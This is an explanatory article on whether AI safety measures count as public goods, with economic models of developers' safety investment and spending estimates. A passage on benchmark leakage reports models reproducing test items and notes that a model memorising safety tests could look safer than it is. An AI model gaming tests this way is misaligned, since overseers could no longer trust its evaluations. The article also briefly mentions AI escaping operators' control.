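# AI safety as a public good and unequal access to safety measures

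## Public goods and the kinds of AI safety measure

AI safety is the work of preventing accidents, misuse and other harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It covers ordinary failures, such as a chatbot revealing private data, and the possibility that a very capable system could escape its operators' control. In 2024 several groups of scientists and officials described AI safety, or some part of it, as a global public good, a category that also includes a stable climate and the eradication of disease. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues compared these statements and asked how well the idea fits.

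Whether AI safety is a public good affects which policies suit it. Markets tend to supply too little of a public good because people can enjoy it while leaving the cost to others, which economists call free riding. Calling AI safety a public good is therefore also an argument for public money and international agreements. But economists reserve the term for goods that nobody can be kept from using and that one person's use doesn't reduce for others, and many AI safety measures may lack one or both properties. For example, a company can keep a safety method to itself, and a government can run out of people to test AI models. Some developers, countries or users then go without, and the usual remedies for public goods may not be the right ones.

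### Rivalry and excludability

A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others. Bread is rival, since two people cannot eat the same slice. A good is excludable if someone can stop others from using it, for example because they have not paid. A streetlight, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, is neither rival nor excludable. Whoever pays for the lamp cannot stop the neighbours from seeing by it, and their use leaves no less light for anyone else. Economists call a good public when it is both non-rival and non-excludable. The two properties combine to give four types of good.

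| | Excludable | Non-excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: a loaf of bread | Common-pool good: fish in the open sea |
| **Non-rival** | Club good: a film in a cinema | Public good: street lighting |

The sea is hard to fence off, but every catch leaves fewer fish. A cinema can turn away anyone without a ticket, but an extra viewer in a half-empty hall takes nothing from the others. Everyone a public good reaches also gets the same level of it. Citizens disagree about how much national defence they want, for example, but they all get the same amount.

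The American economist Paul Samuelson gave the theory of public goods its modern form in 1954, in an article whose argument takes up two and a half pages (Pickhardt, 2009, *Fifty Years after Samuelson's “The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure”*). He defined what he called "collective consumption goods" by non-rivalry alone. *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods* (Desmarais-Tremblay) traces the two-part definition to a paper that the economist Richard Musgrave published in 1969. The four-way table dates from 1973.

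Samuelson and Musgrave disagreed for years about which property mattered more, and their disagreement bears directly on AI. Musgrave at first emphasized exclusion, arguing that if sellers cannot keep out people who do not pay, nobody will pay and the market fails. In comments on a draft of Musgrave's book, Samuelson replied that even if a radio station could find out who was listening, it would be wrong to charge them, because an extra hour of listening costs society nothing and the charge would only put some people off. By 1969 Musgrave had accepted the point and applied it to tolls on an uncrowded bridge.

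The same analysis can be applied to a safety technique instead of a radio programme. On Musgrave's early view, a technique that its developer can keep secret or sell is an ordinary product and poses no special problem. On Samuelson's view, secrecy is wasteful even when it works, because other developers could use the technique without leaving its inventor any less of it. Samuelson's argument assumes that an extra user does no harm, which is a safe assumption for radio listeners but a much less safe one for methods that help attackers as well as defenders.

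James Buchanan introduced club goods to economics in "An Economic Theory of Clubs" (1965). Marciano (2021), in *James Buchanan*, describes a club as a group that shares the cost of something non-rival and limits its use to members who have paid. Swimming pools and sports clubs are the standard examples. Buchanan wanted to know when people would pay for shared things without being forced to by a government, and he concluded that it depends on the size of the group. Members of a small group watch and adapt to one another and may well cooperate, whereas in a large group each person takes everyone else's behaviour as given and sees little point in contributing. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so they could realistically share safety methods among themselves and withhold them from outsiders.

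### How law and technology change what is excludable

Whether a good is excludable often depends less on the good itself than on the technical and legal barriers around it. Satellite television programmes, for example, stayed non-rival while their excludability changed. In the early 1980s, an American household with its own dish could watch HBO, a subscription channel, without paying. Broadcasters then encrypted their signals so that only subscribers' equipment could decode them, which turned a broadcast open to any dish owner into a club good. People later broke one of the main encryption systems on a large scale, and the broadcasts became open to them again.

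A patent gives an inventor the legal right, for some years, to stop other people from using an idea, roughly as scrambling lets a broadcaster stop people from watching a broadcast. Stiglitz (2004), in *Towards a Pro-Development and Balanced Intellectual Property Regime*, borrows Thomas Jefferson's image of knowledge as a candle, which can light another candle without growing dimmer. He counts the restriction a patent imposes as a real loss, because it denies people something that would cost nothing to share, but one that society accepts to give inventors a reason to do the work. He adds that inventors can also profit in other ways, such as through trade secrets and being first to market. For AI companies, secrecy is probably a more important barrier than patents. A developer can exclude others from a method without a patent by not publishing it.

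Whether a good is excludable also depends on enforcement. Cars are private goods partly because good locks are cheap and partly because the state prosecutes thieves, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that cars would become non-excludable if either condition failed. The same entry reports a suggestion that goods may be public because governments provide them, since no one has a reason to invent a way of charging for something the state gives away. This may be wrong as a general account of public goods, but it is a reason not to treat the boundary between public and private goods as fixed, especially in AI safety, where governments are only now deciding what to provide.

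Excludability can also differ from one person to the next. The economist Mancur Olson gave the example of a parade, which people in tall buildings along the route can watch for free while those in the stands need a ticket. Rivalry tends to appear with crowding. An extra viewer in a cinema takes nothing from the others until the hall is full, and an extra ship can steer by a lighthouse without hindering the others until the channel is congested. Most real goods therefore fall somewhere between the categories in the table, and their position can change.

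### A description and a demand

In economics, "public good" describes a thing's properties, not who should supply it or pay for it. Governments sell electricity, which is a private good. Shipowners paid for many British lighthouses through dues collected in port, although lighthouses at that time met the economic definition of a public good. A government may also have excellent reasons to give everyone a private good. Many countries provide vaccines free, for example, although each dose is rival and excludable.

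People who call AI safety a public good often mean something closer to a demand that safety be open to all. This demand is easily confused with the economist's definition of a public good. Blomquist and colleagues write that the framing would imply that safety knowledge and practices be "universally accessible, non-excludable, and beneficial to all", whoever contributed to them. But if a good is non-excludable, nobody can withhold it, so demanding access makes sense only where the good is not, or not yet, public in the economist's sense. Blomquist and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they observe that the benefits of safety may reach everyone while the tools for achieving it remain excludable or rival.

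The United Nations system also uses "digital public good" as an official label for open software, data, content or AI systems that meet nine requirements, including an approved open licence, respect for privacy law and relevance to the UN's development goals. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, a UN-backed body founded in 2019, keeps the register. It held 241 entries at the start of 2026, and very few AI systems had got as far as tentative approval, according to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a report for the United Nations University. The report also explains that an open licence removes the legal barrier to using an AI system, but running the system still takes data, computing power and expertise, which are concentrated in a few places, so a system that is free to everyone can still be out of reach for most people.

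### Six things "AI safety" can mean

According to Blomquist and colleagues, the 2024 statements did not all refer to the same good. Scientists meeting in Venice for the International Dialogues on AI Safety meant technical safeguards and ways of verifying them. The Manhattan Declaration, issued by another group of experts that September, concerned shared scientific understanding of AI. A working report by Chinese researchers was about the ability to govern AI, and a UN advisory body included most of these plus development infrastructure. Even excluding laws and institutions, "AI safety" covers at least six things.

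1. The outcome itself, meaning fewer accidents and less misuse. If AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) stop deleting their users' files by mistake, that is safety in this sense, whoever brought it about.
2. Knowledge of methods. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a system on people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better. Developers went on to use versions of it to make chatbots more helpful and less harmful.
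3. Software tools. Britain's AI Safety Institute released one called Inspect in 2024, a free program with which anyone can build and run tests of AI models.
4. Evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Before a company releases a model, for instance, specialists may probe whether it would give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. Inspect is a program to download; an evaluation is a piece of work on a particular model, and somebody has to have access to the model and time to do it.
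5. Safeguards built into a model or the product around it. A developer can train a chatbot to refuse when a user asks how to make a nerve agent, and add a filter that blocks the answer if the training fails.
6. Access to defensive AI. A hospital's security staff might use an AI model to find flaws in the hospital's software before an attacker does. This belongs under safety because attackers can use AI as well.

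The outcome is what people ultimately want, and everything else on the list is a means to it. Blomquist and colleagues similarly distinguish a core good, such as a stable climate, from the instruments for providing it, such as agreements to cut emissions. A test, a filter or a seat at the hospital's security console is not necessarily a public good just because everyone gains when AI causes fewer accidents, and each of the six may belong in a different cell of the table. The inputs to safety research (computing power, money and specialists) are rival and excludable, even where the resulting knowledge is neither.

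Several kinds of organisation supply these measures. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, build the most capable models. They do a large share of the research on methods, and they decide which safeguards go into their own models and who may use the models for defence. Third-party evaluators test models developed by others. Well-known examples are METR in the United States and Apollo Research in Britain, and both need a developer's cooperation to examine a model before its release. AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI and study its risks. As political priorities changed, the British one was renamed the AI Security Institute and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both in 2025. Universities and nonprofit research groups work mainly on methods and tools, usually with far less computing power than the companies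 have. These categories overlap, since METR is itself a nonprofit, but the organisations have different reasons for sharing their work or withholding it. Academics must publish to advance their careers, while a company may earn more from a method that its rivals do not have.

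## Which AI safety measures are public goods

Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, argued that the safety of AI systems is a public good in the economic sense. They count a system as safe if people can steer it and it inhibits clear misuse, such as political violence. Safety in this sense is non-excludable, they write, because people can benefit from a system's safe operation without paying, and the harm from an unsafe system often falls on people other than its designer or operator. It is non-rival because any number of people can benefit.

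In September 2024, AI scientists from China and Western countries met in Venice for the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), lists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among the participants, all winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) gives the "global nature of these risks" as the reason for using that term. This is an argument from spillovers: if an AI system that escaped human control could harm everyone, preventing the escape would benefit everyone. The statement does not discuss whether any particular safety measure is rival or excludable.

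Blomquist and colleagues read the Venice statement as treating safety protocols and verification methods as non-rival and non-excludable, but the text gives this reading little support. In the statement, scientists ask states to make developers give independent auditors access to their staff, systems and records, and to keep safety research separate from the competition over AI capabilities. Both times, they assume that developers and states can withhold safety measures from others.

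Two weeks after the Venice meeting, 21 researchers and policy experts signed *The Manhattan Declaration on Inclusive Global Scientific Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) in New York, according to Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. The third of its ten points is headed "Fostering AI as a global public good", which applies the label to AI itself rather than to its safety. The most capable AI systems are excludable because companies sell access to them, and "fostering" suggests that the signatories were stating an aim. Blomquist and colleagues take the good to be scientific knowledge, which fits the signatories' commitments to joint research and open science but not the heading, the only place where the declaration uses the phrase. Despite its title, Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* also applies the label to AI itself when it describes the Venice consensus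 as one on "regulating AI as a global public good".

Blomquist and colleagues apply the two criteria and sort the candidates into three layers. The technical layer contains the safety and reliability of AI systems, and shared tools and tests. The knowledge layer contains scientific understanding, and the institutional layer contains governance frameworks, such as agreed incident-response procedures. In each layer they find something that many parties can share without loss and something that restricts access. For example, any country can copy an incident-response procedure, but few specialists can carry it out. The layers are too broad to settle which measures are public goods, because the technical layer includes both a free testing program and a secret filter.

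### The argument and its premises

Put as briefly as possible, the argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Safety benefits people who did not pay for it, and nobody can stop them from benefiting.
2. One person's benefit leaves no less safety for anyone else.
3. Therefore safety is a public good.

The conclusion follows if "safety" means the same thing throughout. The difficulty lies in finding a meaning that makes both premises true.

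Chan and colleagues establish only the first half of premise 1. They show that people benefit without paying, which is a spillover, but a good is non-excludable only if the provider cannot keep non-payers from benefiting. Passers-by enjoy a front garden for free, for example, but the owner could block their view with a wall. Protection from some AI harms is non-excludable. If a safeguard stops someone from making a nerve agent, the developer cannot protect only its subscribers in the city under threat. But a developer could exclude non-payers from some other protections, for instance by giving paying customers a chatbot that guards their private data well and everyone else one that guards it less well.

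Premise 2 is true of safety as an outcome but can be false of the work that produces it, because testers and computer chips can do only one job at a time. The table applies both premises to the six kinds of measure, with evaluations split into three parts because the parts differ.

| Measure | Can anyone exclude others from it? | Does one party's use leave less for others? | Type of good |
|---|---|---|---|
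| Outcome: fewer accidents, less misuse | No, if the harm would hit bystanders; yes, if it would hit only a product's users | No | Public for bystanders, club for users |
| Knowledge of methods | Yes while secret; no once published | No | Club, then public |
| Software tools | Yes if licensed; no if free to download | No | Club or public |
| Evaluations: the testing work | Yes | Yes | Private |
| Evaluations: the test questions | Yes if secret; no if published | Yes, if the use exposes them to training | Club if secret, common-pool if published |
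| Evaluations: the findings | Yes until published | No | Club, then public |
| Safeguards in a product | Yes for its users; no for the people whom misuse would harm | No | Club, with a public spillover |
| Access to defensive AI | Yes | Yes when computing power is short | Private, or club when there is capacity to spare |

Many of the entries depend on someone's decision to publish, license or sell the measure, and a different decision would change its category. Blomquist and colleagues point out that even free software tools, unlike clean air, need people to maintain them, so a tool can be open to everyone and still decay if nobody pays for its upkeep.

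### Published and secret methods

A safety method is equally non-rival whether or not its inventor publishes it. *Position* (2025), which argues that frontier developers should have to release small versions of their models for outside study, draws on the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1962 account of invention as a public good. Because others can copy an idea, private investors spend less on invention than is best for society. But competitors can copy a method only if they know how it works. After OpenAI and DeepMind researchers published their method of training AI on people's judgements, nobody could stop other developers from using it. If they had kept it secret, each competitor would have had to rediscover it. A secret method is therefore a club good, even if only its inventor can use it.

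Blomquist and colleagues argue that restricted safety techniques eventually influence practice across the field, where researchers have usually posted papers and code openly. This is plausible for general ideas, which employees take with them when they change jobs, but less so for large datasets and detailed engineering. Developers could also stop publishing openly.

Chan and colleagues argue that because safety is a public good, developers have an incentive to free-ride on the production of "safety-enhancing" data, such as people's ratings of which answers are less harmful. But this data is an input to safety, and it is excludable because a developer can keep its ratings on its own servers, where competitors cannot train on them without permission. Competitors could still free-ride in a looser sense, by benefiting from public trust in AI that other companies' care had earned. The proposal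 that a public data trust should pay for such data and publish it makes sense because publication would turn excludable data into a public good.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers compulsory insurance for frontier AI, under which developers might jointly own their insurer and fund safety research through it. The paper describes the results of that research as "essentially a public good". If the developers kept the results to themselves, the research would be closer to a club good in Buchanan's sense.

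### Safeguards and the people they protect

How a safeguard can be non-rival and excludable at once is easy to see in the model that Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, builds of one AI provider and several competing firms that rent its model. The firms might be travel agencies whose chatbots could give customers unsound legal advice about cancelling a booking. Both the provider and the firms can collect data to train the model against such errors. The effective amount of safety data behind firm *i*'s chatbot is

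*kᵢ* + (*n* + 1)^ρ

where *kᵢ* is the data that the firm collects for itself and *n* is the data that the provider collects. The exponent ρ adjusts for the provider's data being less relevant to each firm's task. The same *n* appears in full in every firm's formula. The provider does not divide it among its clients, so one more travel agency leaves the others just as well protected, and the provider's safety training is non-rival. Each firm pays a fee for the model, however, and a firm that does not pay gets none of the training. That makes it a club good among the provider's clients.

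Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and counts accidents only through the reputational damage or penalties they bring to firms. By contrast, nearly everyone protected by a filter that blocks instructions for making a nerve agent is outside the market, and few paying customers would ever notice it. The developer can deny anyone access to the filtered product, but it cannot stop them from benefiting when the filter prevents an attack.

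### Tests that lose their value

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that developers and researchers use to compare models. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, call a good benchmark a public good in the technical sense, because one group's use of it does not prevent another's. This is true of running the test but not of training on it, as their own model of how benchmarks age shows.

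In this model, the power of a question to tell the best AI systems apart is

φ(θ − *c*) × (1 − *z*)

where θ is the question's difficulty, *c* is the capability of the best systems, and φ is a function that peaks when the two are equal. A question that every system can answer is useless for comparison, and so is one that none can. The last term, *z*, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the question has become predictable, for instance because it appears in training data. At *z* = 1 the question reveals nothing. A weighted sum over all the questions gives the benchmark's validity, *B*, and the random error in scores has a variance proportional to 1/*B*². Halving the validity therefore quadruples that variance.

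A benchmark can lose value when either *c* or *z* rises, but only the loss from *z* involves rivalry. A rise in *c* makes the questions too easy, and would do so even if nobody had ever used them. But when a developer trains on the questions, *z* rises and the test becomes less informative for everyone else. In this respect, a published benchmark resembles a fishery. Nobody can keep a developer from training on it, and the developer gains a higher score while everyone who relies on the results bears the loss.

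*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measures how far this has gone. The researchers gave four publicly available base models (models not yet trained to act as assistants) a few solved examples and one question from each of 20 benchmarks, then let them keep writing. Some then wrote out other questions and answers from the same benchmark, none of which were in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, along with their reference solutions and a misspelling from the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. When the researchers marked every leaked question as wrong, the Baidu model's average score fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four.

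The adjustment is rough. It overcorrects where a model could have solved a leaked problem unaided, and it misses leaks in which the model rewords the question. In tests of AI agents, the researchers also found signs that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, had been exposed to hidden grading rules. It stated rules absent from its instructions on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. This evidence is weaker than the word-for-word matches because another AI model did the judging.

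These all test capability, but safety tests can leak in the same way. A model that had memorized which answers score well on a safety test could look safer than it is. Chan and colleagues list tests of toxicity, truthfulness and power-seeking among the evaluation data that is most important to keep out of training sets. They add that outsiders have difficulty checking whether a test has leaked, because developers rarely disclose their training data.

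A leak is also hard to undo. According to *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026), deleting the exact questions from the training data is not enough, because paraphrases, fragments of solutions and online discussions of the questions may remain. Prevention works better, and it mostly means restricting access to the test. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) lists private question sets, encrypted test data with a licence that forbids redistribution, and questions published without their solutions. Another precaution is the canary string, a unique piece of text that helps people detect whether a test has entered a training set. Writing new questions may help only briefly, since an outsider can sometimes obtain a benchmark on the day it is written.

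Opening a test to everyone can therefore make it useless, which is a problem for anyone who wants all safety measures to be open. Esposito and Zhang suggest keeping the questions in current use secret while the testing body publishes who governs it, how it chooses its experts, how it checks for leaks and when it retires old questions. Outsiders can then judge whether the test is trustworthy without seeing it. The published account of the procedure would be a public good, while the questions would be a club good.

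### An evaluator's time

A biologist who spends a week testing whether one model will help with weapons cannot spend that week testing another. Esposito and Zhang argue that people who can write questions hard enough for the best models are especially scarce, because the work requires deep knowledge of a field, judgement that can't be reduced to rules, familiarity with how AI systems fail, and skill in designing tests. They think ten thousand less expert evaluators would not replace a hundred such people, because the larger group would mostly write questions that the models can already answer.

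Their evidence is pay data on more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a company that supplies experts for AI training and evaluation. Most earned more per hour through micro1 than in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest, after allowing for field, credentials and experience. This is what one would expect if buyers were competing for a rival input. But the figures come from a single vendor and cover training work as well as testing, so they are weak evidence about safety testers in particular.

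An evaluator's testing is a private good, but it can produce findings that are a public good. Once the evaluator has written a report, any number of people can read it, and if the developer allows publication, nobody can stop them.

### Excludable tools and non-excludable outcomes

Fixes to shared software show the same pattern. In 2014 researchers discovered the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, free software that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. The maintainers released a corrected version that anyone could download, and one website's use of it didn't limit another's, so the fix was about as close to a public good as a safety measure can be. Suppose a company finds the next such flaw with an AI model that only a few customers may use. Access to the model is excludable, and the chips it runs on are rival. But if the company reports the flaw and the maintainers publish a correction,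 anyone can use the fix.

A fix can be public even if the model that found it is not. Everyone gains when AI causes less harm, but this does not mean that the tools for preventing harm must be open to everyone, as a common argument for openness claims. Whether to share a tool depends on the effects of sharing it, and sharing test questions that are still in use would do damage.

Safety tools affect people who don't use them, even when companies sell the tools or keep them secret. A developer can charge customers for a model with a good filter but not the people whom the filter saves from an attack, so its revenue leaves out much of what the filter is worth. Companies' ability to restrict access to safety tools therefore does not show that the market will supply safety like an ordinary product. Blomquist and colleagues raise the corresponding possibility about failures, that patents or trade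 secrets might confine the benefits of a robust system to a few while a failure harmed everyone.

Openness does not guarantee protection either. Website operators had to install the OpenSSL fix before it protected anyone, and a published fix can help attackers find the flaw in systems that still run the old version. A small hospital with no security staff might then be worse off for a time, even though nobody had excluded it from using the fix.

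### Safety as product quality

Even if some safety benefits go to people who do not pay for them, those benefits may be a small part of the total. On this view, much of what developers call safety is ordinary product quality, which customers pay for as they pay for good brakes. Brakes also protect pedestrians, but carmakers need no public subsidy to fit them because drivers want them for their own safety.

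Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a version of this case to Kahn (2025) in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, saying that "businesses value trust and reliability". A manager at the software company Salesforce said that its customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it towards Anthropic because they considered Anthropic's model, Claude, more secure than competing models. By late 2025 Anthropic reported more than 300,000 business customers.

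Most of this testimony comes from people with a commercial interest, and Kahn attributes Claude's success largely to better performance on tasks such as programming. Anthropic's executives also count following instructions and not making things up as part of safety. Customers will certainly pay for those, but by that definition almost any improvement in a model is a safety measure.

The comparison with brakes holds for AI safeguards that protect both the buyer and everyone else, but not all of them do. According to Kahn, many business customers think Claude is harder to push into revealing company secrets, producing hate speech or giving instructions for making a biological weapon. A leaked secret hurts the customer, who therefore has a strong reason to pay for protection. Hate speech embarrasses the customer and also harms others. A biological weapon would mostly harm people who are not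 the developer's customers. Customers might still avoid a company that caused such a disaster, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

For some safeguards, the customer's interest conflicts with the public's. The report gives the example of AI systems that let people make intimate images of others without their consent. The person who wants the image may be a paying user, and the victim usually is not, so a developer may even profit from leaving the safeguard out. Chan and colleagues concede that the commercial cost of taking care depends on how consumers respond to unsafe products, which they call an open question. They think it plausible that people will keep using a product known to enable misuse because it remains useful to them.

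## Whether developers underinvest in safety and withhold what they learn

### Free riding among five developers

Suppose five AI developers could all use a new safety method, such as a better way to stop chatbots from revealing private data. It costs $10 million to develop and is worth $4 million to each developer, or $20 million in total. Once one developer publishes it, the others can use it for free. A developer that pays for it alone spends $10 million to gain $4 million, so each waits for someone else to pay, and nobody develops it even though it is worth twice its cost.

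The five could agree to split the cost, with each paying 2 and gaining 4. But a developer that stayed out would gain the same 4 and pay nothing, and the other four would still gain more than the 2.5 each paid. Developers have a reason to leave until only three remain, each paying about 3.3. If one of those three left, the other two would have to pay 5 each for something worth 4, and they would give up. Three developers might therefore pay while two free-ride. Buchanan's point about small groups applies here, because each of the three can see that the method depends on its contribution.

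If one developer instead values the method at 12, perhaps because it has many more users than the others, it can pay the whole cost of 10 and still gain 2, and the other four benefit without paying. Mancur Olson called such a group "privileged", because at least one member gains enough to provide the good alone. The AI industry may be privileged with respect to some safety methods, since its largest companies gain most from preventing a common error.

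A privileged group gets some of the good but often too little. Samuelson's condition for the efficient amount is that people should keep adding to a public good until the next unit costs as much as it is worth to all of them together:

*MB*₁ + *MB*₂ + … + *MB*₅ = *MC*

Here *MB*₁ is the first developer's benefit from one more unit, and so on for the others, and *MC* is the cost of that unit. Each buyer of a private good such as bread compares the price only with their own benefit. Suppose the developers can improve their method in steps that cost 10 each, and each step is worth less than the one before.

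| Step | Worth to the large developer | Worth to each of the other four | Total worth | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 4 | 28 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 21 | 10 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 14 | 10 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 10 |

The large developer stops after step 1 because step 2 is worth only 9 to it. The five developers together should pay for three steps. The shortfall could be even greater if the method also protected bystanders, because developers don't count that benefit.

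### One model provider and its competing clients

Tsoy studies the same kind of problem between a model provider and the firms that rent its model, such as travel agencies with chatbots. Events in the model happen in this order:

1. The provider chooses how much safety data to collect.
2. The provider bargains with each firm over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm chooses how much safety data of its own to add.
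4. The firms compete for customers by choosing how much to sell.

Each player looks ahead to the later steps, so the model is easiest to follow from the end. A firm earns more when each sale costs it less, and the cost of a sale is

*cᵢ* = *a* + *b* / *Dᵢ*^β

where *Dᵢ* is the effective safety data behind firm *i*'s chatbot, meaning the firm's own data plus the useful part of the provider's. The term *a* is the cost of a sale with a perfectly trained model, *b* sets how expensive accidents are, and β sets how quickly more data reduces them. If β is 0.5, for example, four times as much data halves the cost of accidents.

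Because each extra piece of data helps less than the last, every firm has a target for *D* beyond which more data costs more than it saves. The firm takes what the provider has supplied and collects the rest itself. If the provider supplies more, each firm collects that much less, so the chatbots become no safer until the provider's data alone exceeds the target. At that point the firms stop collecting.

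Competition raises the target. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can win customers from other agencies. It counts those customers as a gain, but for the industry as a whole they have only moved from one member to another. In Tsoy's formulas, a firm values a cut in its own costs more highly than the industry does by a factor of

(2 + γ(*m* − 2)) / (2 − γ)

where *m* is the number of firms and γ runs from 0 for unrelated services to 1 for identical ones. With five firms and a γ of 0.5, the factor is about 2.3. The firms therefore invest more than would maximise their joint profit. This need not be too much for society. In the same example, their investment still falls slightly short of what would be best for firms and customers together, even before counting any direct harm that accidents do to customers.

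The provider's incentive is weaker because it has to share the gain. Suppose extra safety training would cost the provider 10 and be worth 4 to each of five firms. The provider must pay for the training before it bargains over fees with each firm separately. If it can secure 40% of each firm's gain, it collects 1.6 from each and 8 in total, so it skips the training even though the firms would together gain 20. The firms would do better to pay jointly in advance, but because they negotiate separately, none has a reason to offer more. Competition strengthens the provider's incentive, because a firm will pay a higher fee to keep up with its rivals. Tsoy therefore concludes only that the provider may underinvest.

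Regulators could change these incentives with audits, fines or subsidies, and Tsoy assumes they can enforce all of these perfectly. An audit that requires a minimum amount of safety training from the provider never lowers the total. A low minimum only shifts work from the firms to the provider, which saves money because the provider's data serves every client. A minimum above the firms' target makes the chatbots safer, but a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market.

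Fines for accidents raise *b*, so total investment goes up and profits go down. Subsidies raise both safety and profits but cost public money, and they work only if they go to the right party. A subsidy to the firms makes the chatbots safer while the firms are still adding to the provider's data, but once they have stopped, the subsidy has to go to the provider.

All of this concerns everyday errors, such as a chatbot's bad legal advice, and not catastrophic risks.

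### When a weak rule makes products less safe

A safety rule that applies only to firms adapting another company's AI model can lower safety, according to Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. In the simplest version of their model, one company creates a general-purpose AI model and a specialist adapts it, for instance for medical screening. The creator sets an initial level of safety, the specialist raises it, and the two share revenue that grows with the final level.

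Suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 4, which the companies split equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The table compares three sets of rules.

| Rule | Creator adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Creator's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Finished product must reach 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
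| Creator must reach 1.2 and finished product 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

The rule in the second row makes the product less safe, even though the product already reached 2 without it. The creator can now do nothing and still count on a product at 1.8, because the specialist must either fill the gap or give up its remaining profit. The creator saves money, and the specialist loses most of its profit.

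The rules in the third row bind both companies and leave both better off. Without them, neither would add 1.2, because it would pay for all of the extra safety but receive only half of the revenue. The rules overcome this free riding because each company knows the other must also do its part.

Tsoy finds that weak rules do not backfire, and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simplified costs and lack of competition between client firms. The models also differ in how the client responds when the creator cuts back and no rule applies. Tsoy's firms make up the whole shortfall, so a weak rule gives the provider no new opportunity to shift work onto them. The specialist in the example adds one unit however little the creator has done, and fills the gap only if the law requires it.

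Which of these is more realistic probably depends on the harm. A travel agency can train its chatbot on its own booking terms, but it can hardly be expected to remove a model's knowledge of nerve agents. A rule that doesn't cover the model's creator seems more likely to backfire for dangers like that.

### How much safety is worth paying for

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) does include catastrophe in its model. A developer divides its computing power between research on more capable AI systems, safety research and customers. More safety research therefore means either less service for customers or less capability research, which delays new systems.

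In Gan's main calculation, taking computing power from customers early lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the probability starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. These figures depend heavily on assumptions about how well safety research works, and they describe what a regulator would choose. A developer that cut its customers' service on its own could lose them to competitors, while the lower risk would benefit everyone.

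The economist Charles Jones has estimated how much a whole country should be willing to spend. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value that US government agencies place on saving a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per person in the United States. His main calculation assumes that:

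- AI carries a one-time 1% risk of human extinction, about ten years from now;
- no amount of spending could remove more than half of that risk;
- spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part;
- the welfare of future generations counts for nothing.

On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If future generations are given as much total weight as one more population the size of today's, optimal spending rises to 29.5% of GDP a year.

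The answer is very sensitive to how well the money works. Jones shows that spending nothing is best when, approximately,

ξ × *T* × *W* < 1

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, *T* is the number of years available, and *W* is what removing that risk would be worth, in years of GDP. In the main case this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1. If spending were only a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6, and the right amount to spend would be zero.

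Nobody has measured ξ, so Jones ran the model 10 million times, varying ξ and most of the other assumptions. The initial risk, for example, ranged from 0% to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in about a third of the runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65%.

Even 1% of US GDP would be more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson's (2026) interview with Jones. That exceeds all private investment in American AI in 2025, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts at $285.9 billion, so developers' own safety budgets could hardly cover it.

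Actual spending is far smaller. The funders listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated in November, gave about $570 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Jones's 1% is nearly 170 times the 2026 figure. The 2026 figure includes some grants twice, and more than half of it is $1 billion from the foundation Coefficient Giving for catastrophic risks of all kinds.

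The bulletin covers philanthropy and leaves out spending by governments and AI companies. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's total spending on computing power and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter.

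Part of that computing power served customers, so 6% of the whole bill, or about $2.4 billion a year, is a generous estimate for safety research. Even if five companies each spent that much, the total would be $12 billion. That total leaves out salaries, but they are unlikely to close a gap of roughly $300 billion.

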